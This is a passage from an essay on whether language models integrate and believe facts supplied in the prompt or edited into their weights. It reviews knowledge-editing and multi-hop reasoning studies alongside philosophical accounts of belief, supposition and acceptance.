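| Already known: excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| New: excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradictory: excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

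The scores cover GPT-4o, with and without chain of thought, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. Written reasoning therefore didn't solve either model's problem with contradictory premises. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new links to about 90% but barely helped with contradictory ones.

These questions are a poor measure of how often a model ignores its prompt, because the right answers are debatable. Someone could accept that heavy rain expands deserts and still reply that it rots cacti, since the premise changes only one effect of rain. As with edited facts, some apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements about what the premise implies.

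Yamin and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment, for which they trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. Once the models could chain two stored facts, the researchers fine-tuned them to answer as if a premise in the prompt had replaced one of the facts. These models made the opposite mistake. They soon learned to repeat the last item in the premise but never learned to ignore irrelevant premises reliably, although a third of the training examples required it. When the researchers instead mixed such examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds of question. A transformer can evidently learn when to override a stored fact, but fine-tuning may be too late to teach this. The researchers suspect that commercial models tend to rely on memory because their developers train them to be factual.

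The effect of a contradiction also depends on how the prompt presents it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier findings that seem to disagree. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage; in the other, they followed the prompt 96% of the time when it contained fluent evidence for the new answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, which suggests that a bare sentence is a weak way to present Lena Hart's citizenship.

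Models are also more likely to ignore the prompt when it updates a fact that can change over time, such as a person's citizenship or a country's prime minister, which is the sort of fact people most need to update. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a fact's changeability is the best predictor of whether a model will do this, ahead of its popularity.

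Models can also be wrong to follow the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge hardly affect performance on tasks that require little knowledge but substantially reduce it on tasks that require a lot. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a case in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt plausibly contradicted that knowledge. Simply making models trust the prompt more wouldn't solve the problem, because a well-integrated fact should affect only the questions it bears on.

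### Conflicts with real updates

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used true facts, which makes their test more relevant to keeping a model current. They built 500 multi-hop questions from Wikidata as it stood in September 2025. The questions required four facts on average. They asked each model about every fact ten times and counted the fact as missing if the right answer wasn't the most common response. They then put the missing facts into the prompt and let the model write out its reasoning.

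When the prompt supplied the missing facts, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 91.6% for Qwen-3 8B and from 49.8% to 93.7% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 32.6% to 34.0% for Llama 3.2 11B. Model size can't explain Llama's small gain, because Qwen-3 1.7B reached 90.9%. Many of the facts were newer than the models, so they filled gaps as well as contradicting old answers. Even so, the results suggest that a model with suitable training can usually combine believable updates with what it already knows.

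The same study shows that a model can mention a fact without using it well. On programming tasks, where the facts described how to call software libraries, o4-mini included every required fact in its reasoning 77.0% of the time. It did this and also produced a working program only 40.6% of the time. Some of the programs may have failed for reasons unrelated to those facts.

Newer models still reason less accurately about unfamiliar content, though the drop is smaller. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and replaced the names and numbers with invented ones. The text contained all the information needed, and the reasoning required stayed the same. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points of accuracy. Claude Sonnet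 4.6, the strongest model, lost 7.8.

That comparison measures unfamiliarity more than conflict, because the model has no stored biography of an invented person to contradict. The researchers therefore also replaced only some of the details. Accuracy was lowest when they replaced about half, and partly recovered as they replaced the rest. False details about a familiar person seem to be harder for the model than a document about someone it has never encountered. Hart's naturalisation is closer to the case of the familiar person, though it changes only one detail.

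When models failed on the fully invented documents, they gave the original article's answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that models recite a memorised answer instead of reasoning, but it is weak evidence about the half-replaced documents, where familiar names could still prompt a memorised answer.

Written reasoning raised accuracy but did not close the gap. The version of OLMo 3 7B that reasons at length scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on the real documents and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones. GPT-OSS 20B also had a significant gap at all three levels of reasoning effort.

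It is still unclear what inside a model keeps it from using a fact in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the answer stored in the weights. Heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two answers changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is unlikely to make a model use its prompt reliably.

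### Questions that don't name the subject

A prompt might state that Hart is now Japanese, and the user might ask which embassy the soloist on a certain recording should call about a lost passport. The new fact becomes relevant only once the model recalls that the soloist is Hart. On the RippleEdits benchmark, with the new facts given in the prompt, GPT-NeoX did worse on questions like this than on questions where the reasoning starts from the edited fact, but LLaMA did equally well on both.

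*Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related failure called edit skipping. It occurs in systems like MeLLo, which store edits as text and search them at each step. Suppose an edit changes the president of the United States, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. If the model's first subquestion is "Who is the First Lady?", the search may miss the edit about the president, and the model then answers from memory.

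A subquestion can also be too specific. One edit placed Los Angeles in Asia, but the model wrote a subquestion about which state the city is in. Because the edit was about the city's continent, the model didn't use it and gave the wrong final answer.

The researchers' system, IRAKE, addresses this by searching for edits before the model breaks up the question. It retrieves a few edits that may be relevant, has the model choose one, and shows the model the question that edit answers, such as "Who is the president of the USA?" The model then tends to write a subquestion that matches the edit. IRAKE withholds the new fact at this stage because a statement that contradicts the model's stored knowledge might disrupt its reasoning.

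With Llama 3 8B and the edits from all 2,002 test cases in the store, IRAKE answered 55.2% of cases correctly with this guidance and 42.1% without it. When the store held only one case's edits (at most four), the guidance still raised accuracy from 43.4% to 65.3%, so a crowded store can't be the main cause.

This is good evidence about search systems but weaker evidence about facts in the prompt, because a skipped edit often never reaches the prompt. With only four edits, a user could put them all in the prompt, where the model could attend to the relevant one. The experiment does show that written reasoning doesn't prevent skipping, because the model skips the edit while writing its steps. The three models in the main comparison date from 2024, so how often current frontier models skip edits is an open question. Larger models may be better at noticing that a fact is relevant, since Llama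 3.3 70B applied facts from a persuasive prompt to tasks that never mentioned them.

### A structure that the prompt implies but never states

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of unrelated words. The researchers had placed the words on a hidden grid and generated each sequence by moving between adjacent squares, so a model could learn which words were neighbours without a description of the grid. In other tests, they arranged the words along a line and listed pairs of neighbours in the prompt.

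With enough text, the models' hidden states came to resemble the grid. One of the two measures was

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average hidden state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The researchers divided this sum by the same sum over all pairs of words. A lower value means that the states for neighbouring words are closer together than those for words in general.

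The researchers then tested whether models could use this internal map. The four open models, OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, reliably produced a valid next word when continuing the sequence themselves. They struggled when the sequence was in a user's message and they had to start a reply. The maps were about equally accurate in both cases, so a poorer map can't explain the difference.

A second task tested whether models could use the map for something new. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two squares below it, and then asked for the match of a new word. The open models mostly did badly, scoring about 40% on a four-by-four grid. For a one-square rule, guessing any neighbour would have scored 33%. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%. These models could learn the rule from examples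 but couldn't apply it to a map they had formed themselves.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" when a researcher can read it from the hidden states but it does not affect the response. An inert representation resembles the stored rule of grammar in Stich's example.

The reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better. They had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Limiting written reasoning often hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, while switching it off sometimes greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' hidden states, so the failures don't show that the models had a map but didn't use it. When asked to describe the structure, the two Gemini models usually recognised a grid.

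Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates. In-context editing normally states the new fact outright, so the result has very limited implications for it. The failure could matter when a prompt only implies a fact. For example, a year of Hart's border records might show which passport she holds without stating it. Nobody has tested whether models miss such facts for the same reason.

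### Seven sentences that defeat an 8B model

A fact can also stay unused because the model never learned to link statements in its prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens of text. The test of linking takes seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three more say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for one of those other people's years. For example:

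Ann was born in 1987.

Dan was born in the same year as Ann.

When was Dan born?

Guessing among three possible years scores 33.3%, and almost every model stayed within five points of that. Only the 8B transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. Yet the models were at least 99% accurate at recalling one of five birth years stated directly, so their difficulty was in getting from Dan to Ann's year, not in recalling hers.

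The much stronger models in ImplicitHop's comparison followed every two-link chain in the prompt without written reasoning, though they did worse on longer chains. Size explains only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B is no larger than the biggest models Allen-Zhu tested but had about 15 times as much training text, and the earlier Llama 3 8B had partial success among ten decoy chains. Allen-Zhu also tested the models straight after pretraining, before any training in following instructions or reasoning. Released models usually get both, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from the extra text and how much from this later training.

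Allen-Zhu argues that later training is an unreliable remedy because it works best on skills the model already has, and recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. The toy models support this advice, since they learned to handle counterfactual premises only when their original training included such examples.

The test required an immediate answer, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning would help. It probably would if the model wrote the right step. Once the model has written "Dan was born in the same year as Ann", it only has to find Ann's birth year, which these models can do almost perfectly. But without further training, a model may not write that step unprompted.

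### One relevant fact among many

Feng and colleagues also tested how updates for other questions in the prompt affect the results. They pooled the missing facts from 1, 10, 100 or 500 questions. The largest pool held at most about 2,000 facts, or 25,000 tokens, judging by the average length of a fact. The percentages below use a strict score, which requires the right answer and reasoning that includes every necessary fact.

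| Model | 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, longer reasoning | 73.6 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini | 79.6 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Longer reasoning made interference much worse for Qwen-3 8B. Long reasoning isn't always harmful, since o4-mini also reasons at length and its score hardly changed. The strict score may also exaggerate Qwen-3 8B's decline. When the smaller Qwen-3 1.7B reasoned at length with only one question's facts in the prompt, it gave the right answer 51.2% of the time, but only 6.4% of its responses met the strict standard. The results for larger pools don't separate wrong answers from right ones with a missing step. Some of the facts may also have been unnecessary, since two models used to check the data classified only 88% of them as necessary.

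Searching for the relevant facts was no better than putting them all in the prompt. When the pool held updates for 500 questions, Qwen-3 8B scored 24.7% using MeLLo to search it, less than half its score with the whole pool in the prompt.

Ordinary text can also interfere, especially in models that don't rely on attention. Linear models compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. Allen-Zhu mixed five birth years with 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and asked for one of the years. The 8B transformers were over 97% accurate, but the best linear model of that size was only 68.2% accurate. Some recent models combine the two designs, so they could have this weakness too.

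The usual test of long prompts requires the model to find an odd sentence, such as one announcing a "magic number", in a long text. This can miss the problem, because an odd sentence stands out more than a line about Hart's citizenship in the middle of her biography. With 500 tokens of text, all the 1T-token models that Allen-Zhu tested scored at least 99.4% on this test, including linear models that recalled an ordinary birth year as little as 72.5% of the time. The steady scores of GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are better evidence, because their prompts were full of similar facts. However, those models date from April 2025, and 25,000 tokens is a small part of what current frontier models accept, so the results don't show how reliably a model would use a new fact in a much longer prompt.

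## Do facts in the context count as beliefs?

A model usually draws more inferences from a fact in the prompt than from the same fact edited into its weights, but that doesn't settle whether it believes the fact, because people also reason fluently from things they only suppose. Facts edited into the weights last from one conversation to the next, as beliefs do, but a model can often report an edited fact without being able to reason from it. The case for counting a fact in the prompt as a belief is strongest when the fact is plausible and the prompt states it as true, and weakest when a user asks the model to imagine something false.

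### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Access and integration concern what a belief does. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) discuss what kind of thing a belief has to be. They argue that when people talk about the mind in everyday terms, they assume beliefs have three properties, which together make up "propositional modularity". On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the others stay the same. They are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, such as that the train will be late. They are also causally active, since they help produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

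In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying. Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have spent the evening is closed for the season, and that the train the butler claims to have caught no longer runs. Either belief would have been enough to support the inference, but on the everyday view there is normally a fact about which one he used, and the other may have played no part.

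Ramsey and colleagues wanted to show that some neural networks have no states of this kind. They trained a small network, with four hidden units, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, that fish have eggs. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no single part of the second network held the fact about fish. They concluded that if human memory works like that, there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument that uses such networks to conclude that there are no beliefs.

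Facts stored in a language model's weights also seem not to be discrete, since changing one can change others. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, updated one fact at a time in models of roughly 100 million parameters. Changing an award that Mary Good received, for instance, shouldn't change a model's answer about where she studied. On one dataset, though, the models kept only 41–48% of their answers to questions that shared a subject with the update but were logically unrelated to it.

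It is also doubtful that these models' stored states have definite content. If a stored state means that Good won a certain medal, rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. The models answered reworded questions consistently 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. On the first dataset, they were consistent 91.8% of the time when the original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong, so a model's right answers look more like beliefs than its wrong ones. The models are tiny by current standards, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

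Forgetting a single edited fact is hard for a model of any size because of how ROME calculates edits. In the two-number example, Hart's edit had the shift (3, 1), and another cellist's key overlapped hers by 60%. Suppose someone next edits the other cellist's citizenship, and later withdraws Hart's edit by subtracting it from the matrix. ROME calculated the second edit with Hart's already in place, so the subtraction leaves the output for the other cellist off by 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1.8, 0.6).

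Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden discrete code in such networks would seriously undermine their argument. Targeted editing changes one named fact, which shows that researchers can add something fairly separate to the weights. This doesn't establish that such a code exists, because the model may not have kept the old fact separate. The location where an edit works has also turned out to be an unreliable sign of where the fact was.

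### Deleting a sentence from the prompt

In the prompt, discreteness seems to come free, and there is a simple way to check it. Delete one sentence and see which conclusions disappear. Suppose that the prompt contains three sentences:

A. Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan.

B. Lena Hart's next concert is in Toronto.

C. The festival pays the permit fee of every soloist who isn't a Canadian citizen.

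A model whose weights still hold Hart's old citizenship ought to answer as follows.

| Question | All three | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of her country? | Tokyo | Ottawa | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Where does she play next? | Toronto | Toronto | Unknown | Toronto |
| Does the festival pay her permit fee? | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |

If C(P) is the set of conclusions that the model draws from a prompt P, the conclusions that depend on a sentence s are

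D(s) = C(P) \ C(P − s)

that is, those it draws with s in the prompt and not without it. The sentence is causally active if D(s) isn't empty. It is functionally discrete if D(s) contains the conclusions that rest on s and leaves the rest alone. Its content, and not merely its wording, does the work if a paraphrase or translation of s leaves C(P) as it was.

Experiments that add facts to the prompt run this test in reverse. LLaMA did only moderately well, because an added sentence changed some of its answers about unrelated facts. GPT-4.1-mini came much closer to discreteness, because hundreds of other updates in the prompt hardly affected its score.

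Clouseau's case is one of several ways the test can mislead. If the prompt also mentions that Hart voted in Japan's last election, deleting sentence A may leave the answer at Tokyo even though the model had been relying on A. The same can happen if the weights already contain the fact. Deleting sentence A and the voting sentence separately, then together, would show that either was enough, but not which one the model used. Researchers would have to intervene on the hidden states to find that out.

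Deleting a sentence from a prompt can also remove a name, the topic, or what a later "she" refers to, and a conclusion may disappear for that reason. Swapping a word is therefore safer than deleting the sentence, and it lets us predict the result more exactly. If "Japan" becomes "Brazil", the capital should change to Brasília and the answer about the permit fee should stay "yes".

Written reasoning causes a different problem. Once the model has written that Hart's capital is Tokyo, that conclusion stays in the model's own text even if a researcher deletes sentence A. People also remember conclusions after forgetting the grounds for them, so this doesn't count against treating facts in the context as beliefs. But to find out what A contributes, a researcher also has to delete everything the model derived from it.

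Facts in a prompt can be removed one at a time, but this may be a property of the text rather than the model. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of a computer running a word processor, which stores sentences so that someone who knew the memory addresses could erase one and leave the others untouched. Nobody thinks the word processor believes what it stores, so being able to remove sentences separately from a prompt shows little about whether the model believes them. The informative part of the test is which conclusions the model stops drawing when a sentence is removed, because that depends on how the model was using the sentence.

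### How promiscuous are facts in the prompt?

By that standard, there is a good case for counting facts in the prompt as beliefs. Strong models chain these facts together, can usually reverse them, and can apply them to tasks that never mention them. The facts also support everyday psychological predictions. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of people who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains. When they come to believe that there is snow, they typically conclude that the train will be late, and anyone can predict this without knowing anything about their brains. Similarly, one can predict that a capable model given both statements will expect the train to be late, without knowing which model it is. For a fact edited into the weights, the prediction depends on the editing method, the layer, and the fact's position in the chain of reasoning.

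However, most of the evidence covers a narrow range of premises. The main benchmarks take their questions from Wikidata, so they don't include the arbitrary premises that Stich's standard requires, such as the one about the museum door.

A few experiments come close to Stich's test, which requires a model to combine a fact and a conditional, one from the prompt and the other from its weights. Lampinen and colleagues' syllogisms used arbitrary premises, but both premises came from the same source. CaKE's exercises about "the green country" do combine the two sources, but they are used to train the model rather than to test it.

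Yamin and colleagues' question about Timmy is even closer, because the prompt supplied the arbitrary link between rain and vegetables, and the model had to add from memory that vegetables are good for him. The answers are open to dispute, but scores of 60–75% are far below the near-perfect scores for two-hop chains. This suggests that benchmark results overstate how freely models combine a fact in the prompt with others.

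A fair score for the museum test would compare the new fact with facts that the same model learned in pretraining. With two colours, and with the colours swapped in half the questions so that a liking for "green" earns nothing, it could be

I = (a_new − 0.5) / (a_old − 0.5)

where a_new is the model's accuracy on conditionals about Hart and a_old its accuracy on the same conditionals about people whose citizenship it has always known. A model that scored 60% for Hart and 90% for the others would get 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Running the test with the fact in the prompt and again with the fact in the weights would put both routes on one scale.

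### Suppositions enter into the same inferences

Even if the model scored perfectly on that test, one could seriously object that it only supposes, rather than believes, that Hart is Japanese. If Nichols and Stich's account of the mind in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* is right, no test of inference alone could distinguish supposing from believing.

Nichols and Stich sort mental states into boxes, with beliefs in one and desires in another. Each box stands for a causal role, not a place in the brain. They add a Possible World Box, a workspace for describing what the world would be like if some premise were true. Pretending begins when a premise enters this workspace, for example that the people in the room are having a tea party. The pretender's ordinary beliefs also become available there, and a mechanism called the UpDater removes or changes those that clash with the premise, just as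 it would if the person had learned something new. The ordinary inference mechanism then draws conclusions from the result. Nichols and Stich suspect that beliefs and pretended premises share one representational "code", so the mechanism processes both in the same way.

The inferences people make while pretending can be quite exact. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, children pretended to fill two toy cups, and the experimenter turned one of them upside down. When asked to point to the empty cup, two-year-olds chose the overturned one, although both had been empty all along. When Nichols and Stich had students act out a visit to a fast food restaurant, the student playing the cashier took $20 in play money for an order of $4.85 and gave back $15.15.

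Everything a good model does with sentence A could happen in such a workspace. The premise goes in, the UpDater removes Hart's Canadian citizenship, and the inference mechanism derives Tokyo, the permit fee and the green door. A supposition can therefore have inferential promiscuity and holistic integration too. Stich's standard does separate beliefs from states like the stored rule of grammar, as he intended, but it wasn't designed to separate beliefs from suppositions.

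To tell belief from supposition, one has to look at what happens outside the inference. According to *On the relation between pretense and belief*, a child who spills pretend tea expects the table to be wet in the game but not in reality. Nichols and Stich call this separation cognitive quarantine, and it also applies to action. One of their students, pretending to have heard a burglar, picked up a real telephone and dialled 911, but made sure the call didn't go through. On their account, she wanted to act roughly as she would if there were a burglar and believed that in that case she would phone the police, so her supposition affected her action only through that conditional belief.

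Forgetting between conversations is no evidence that a language model merely supposed the facts in its prompt. It resembles quarantine, since those facts have no effect on the next conversation, but the model loses everything in the prompt when the conversation ends, including whatever it accepted without reservation. People who pretend, by contrast, remember afterwards what they were pretending.

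Better tests stay within one conversation. A user could say that the exercise is over and ask which passport to declare to the airline. Or the test could require an agent with access to a booking system to spend real money on Hart's permit. A model that was only supposing the prompt's claims were true should, like the student with the telephone, stop going along with them when the consequences become real. In Slocum and colleagues' test of deliberate pretence, the model similarly stopped going along with some of the falsehoods when a wrong answer would have hurt someone.

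### Does stating the fact as true make a difference?

Much of the evidence for combination is open to the objection. Cohen and colleagues' prompts began with "Imagine that", so their results show little more than how far a model follows the consequences of a supposition. Most people who update a model state the fact, as one might tell Henry where his keys are, rather than ask the model to imagine it. Among people, a plain statement from a trusted source normally produces belief.

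However, the wording of a statement doesn't determine whether the model treats it as true. Qwen3-8B's hidden states tended to represent a false statement in the prompt as false even when the prompt asserted it without qualification. A model that represents a statement as false but still answers as if it were true is doing something close to pretending.

Plausible facts are a better test because they need not conflict with what the model already knows. Qwen-3 8B readily used the true updates in Feng and colleagues' study, with no sign of reservation, which fits the belief account well. But because nobody challenged the facts or raised the stakes, the model would look the same if it had accepted them only for the sake of the question. When users did object, in Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, even specially trained models often abandoned facts about events after the knowledge cutoff, though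 they had no competing answer stored.

Belief and pretence may not be the only options. In *Believe It or Not: On Multiplying Classes of Belief-like States*, Thompson (2016) reviews several states that resemble belief, including acceptance. Belief is usually thought to be involuntary and to respond to evidence, whereas acceptance is closer to a deliberate commitment. Acceptance can serve a practical purpose, and several philosophers give it a role in planning and deciding. For example, a barrister can accept her client's story during a trial without believing it, and unlike someone who is pretending, she acts on it in earnest.

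An assistant that reads in its instructions that Hart is Japanese, and then fills in her real forms accordingly, seems to fit this description. Acceptance would explain why models use facts from the prompt in practical tasks and why they drop them when a user merely objects, since a premise taken from one speaker can lapse when another withdraws it. The users who objected were disputing false facts, though, so the models' stored knowledge may also have contributed. Supposition seems the wrong word for a plausible fact stated as true. Belief and acceptance predict the same answers until someone objects, and models' tendency to give in to an objection made without evidence favours acceptance.

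### Should the word belong to the weights?

Someone could object that reading a fact in the prompt doesn't make it one of the model's beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues point out that most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they haven't thought about it today. Beliefs typically last, and people have a great many at once. For this reason, Ramsey and colleagues refused to identify beliefs with patterns of activation, which exist in a network only while it handles the relevant input. A fact in the prompt depends on such patterns, whereas a fact in the weights is always there.

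Part of this argument doesn't apply to transformers. The networks of 1990 could have only one pattern of activation at a time, but a transformer keeps a hidden state for every token it has read, so it can hold many facts from the prompt at once. A belief can also be new and short-lived. In Stich's discussion of perception, a person who sees a pig a few metres away immediately comes to believe that there is a pig nearby. Even if she forgets it within the hour, she still believed it. Reading a prompt could give a model short-lived beliefs in the same way.

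Another part of Stich's account counts against treating facts stored in the weights as beliefs. On his account, a belief can lead to other beliefs, and almost any other belief can lead to it. He contrasts the belief that a dot on the left retina lies slightly nearer the nose with the state in the visual system that carries the same information. A person could reach the belief from an instrument reading or the word of someone she trusts, but probably no belief could bring about the state in her visual system. Stored facts in a deployed model are rather like that state, because the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. No conclusion it reaches, however well supported, can become a stored fact until someone trains it again. The model can, however, write the conclusion into the context and use it from there.

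The isolation of edited facts is the more familiar problem, and it was known before ROME. When Hase, Diab and colleagues updated small models on statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate", the updates almost always succeeded, but the models were right about entailed statements, such as that a viper has a brain, only 72–76% of the time. Facts the models had learned in the ordinary way weren't fully integrated either. Before any update, the models scored 85.6% for consistency with what their answers entailed, but only 16.5% for contrapositives. (The contrapositive of "vertebrates have brains" is that whatever has no brain isn't a vertebrate.) The updated facts did only somewhat worse than the models' other facts.

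In people, access and integration go together well enough for Thompson to arrange belief and its relatives along both at once.

| State | Can the person report it? | How far does it enter into inference? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit belief | At once | To a high degree | This cat is black |
| Implicit belief | With a little effort | To some degree | This cat is black |
| Tacit belief | Once she has worked it out | Not yet | 1567885 is an odd number |
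| Subdoxastic state | No | Only in limited ways | A rule used in understanding speech |

A fact that ROME has written into GPT-J doesn't fit any row of the table. The model reports it immediately, as if it were an explicit belief, but reasons from it about as narrowly as if it were subdoxastic. One could add a row, as Tamar Gendler did for people who sincerely avow one thing but react as though they thought another. She called the extra state alief, an automatic, associative response that changes with habit and not with evidence. An edited model that completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" does seem to be associating more than inferring. But Gendler's aliefs also involve feelings and impulses to act. Thompson advises adding a category only if it differs clearly from its rivals and explains enough to justify adding it, and he doubts that alief meets those conditions.

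Stich's remarks on the enlarged pupils suggest a way to do without a new category. Asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had. Asking one of the men whether the girl's pupils are larger in one photograph may instead lead him to form a belief, partly caused by his earlier state. Either description could apply when an edited model writes "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" in its reasoning and then answers "Tokyo". Stich preferred the second for the pupils because the earlier state had been so isolated. By that reasoning, the edit would be a cause of the belief and the belief itself would appear in the context, which fits the results with chain of thought.

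An edited fact may be isolated partly because of how it enters the model. Hase and colleagues ask why a small amount of fine-tuning on inputs and outputs should correspond to any process of belief revision that the model has learned. In Nichols and Stich's terms, an edit puts a new sentence into the Belief Box without using the UpDater. When a fact is in the prompt, the model processes it using whatever it has learned about taking in new information.

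### Is the standard too strict?

People fail this standard too. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a man may have long believed his keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom for them. They cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, whose *Minimal Rationality* (1986) notes that such absent-mindedness is common and sometimes disastrous. A model that knows of Hart's naturalisation but drafts a contract treating Hart as a Canadian has made a similar mistake. One such contract is little evidence about whether the model believes the fact, but absent-mindedness is a less plausible explanation if the model gets the contract wrong every time and still gives the right citizenship whenever it is asked.

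To explain failures that follow a pattern, some philosophers propose that a mind consists of fragments. Thompson attributes versions of this idea to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Andy Egan. Each fragment is a coherent set of beliefs isolated from the others, so a person can act on one set in some situations and on a conflicting set in others. This fits the model that used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to find the error in a text. It also fits a prompted model that treats Hart as Japanese until a user objects. Thompson's other options are to call the believer irrational for holding both beliefs at once, or to say that two different kinds of state are involved.

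However, fragmentation can make the definition of belief too broad. If a fragment can be as small as one question and its answer, every entry in a lookup table is a belief. To be useful, the idea must require that a belief combine freely with the others in its fragment. An AlphaEdit fact comes fairly close to this when the question names its subject, since Qwen2.5-7B could then chain it with other facts about as often as it could chain facts it already knew. ROME edits in GPT-J do not, because many of the multi-hop questions the model failed began from the edited subject.

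It is just as unhelpful to count everything that enters into an inference as a belief. Gilbert Harman argued that perceivers draw inferences from the stimulation of their retinas, that inference relates only beliefs, and hence that the stimulations are themselves beliefs. By that rule, every fact in this comparison would be a belief, whether it was given in the prompt or edited into the weights. Stich agreed that even the early stages of perception probably involve inference, but gave up the principle that only beliefs take part in it. He also held that a state represents something to the degree that it resembles the corresponding belief, with no fixed minimum, and that how much resemblance is needed depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a model to answer questions about current office-holders can accept less resemblance than someone who wants it to draft contracts.

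### Does the belief belong to the whole system?

A belief may belong to the prompt and the weights together. The weights produce no inferences until the model has something to read, and a prompt is only text without a model to read it. When an edited model reasons its way to Tokyo in writing, it uses both its weights and the text in its context. One could say that the whole system believes Hart is Japanese, much as a person believes things that no single part of her brain believes.

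On this view, only the results with chain of thought count, because direct answering tests only part of the system that holds the belief. Edited facts then look considerably better than they do under direct answering, but still not as good as facts in the prompt. Written reasoning only partly restored GPT-J's multi-hop score, and it can't help when the model doesn't notice that the fact is relevant.

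A drawback of this view is that the believer changes with every conversation. A system with sentence A in its prompt believes that Hart is Japanese, and the next system, with the same weights but a different prompt, believes that she is Canadian. Hase and colleagues include a form of this problem in their list of open problems. They ask whether a language model has a single set of beliefs or expresses those of different agents depending on the context, and which beliefs an edit should update. They also ask whether a model is more like a database, a passive store of data that people curate.

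It is also hard to say what counts as part of the believer. GWalk relies on a program outside the model to look up the edits. If that program is part of the believer, so is the spreadsheet that updates Hart's head of government, and the standard for belief becomes too low. A reasonable limit is to count an outside store only if the model itself decides what to look up and can use what it finds in ways nobody planned for. A model that searches its notes on its own initiative, discovers that Hart has changed her citizenship and rewrites the travel clause of her contract would meet this standard. GWalk wouldn't, because its program is built to follow chains of relations and can't use a fact outside them, such as the colour of a museum door.
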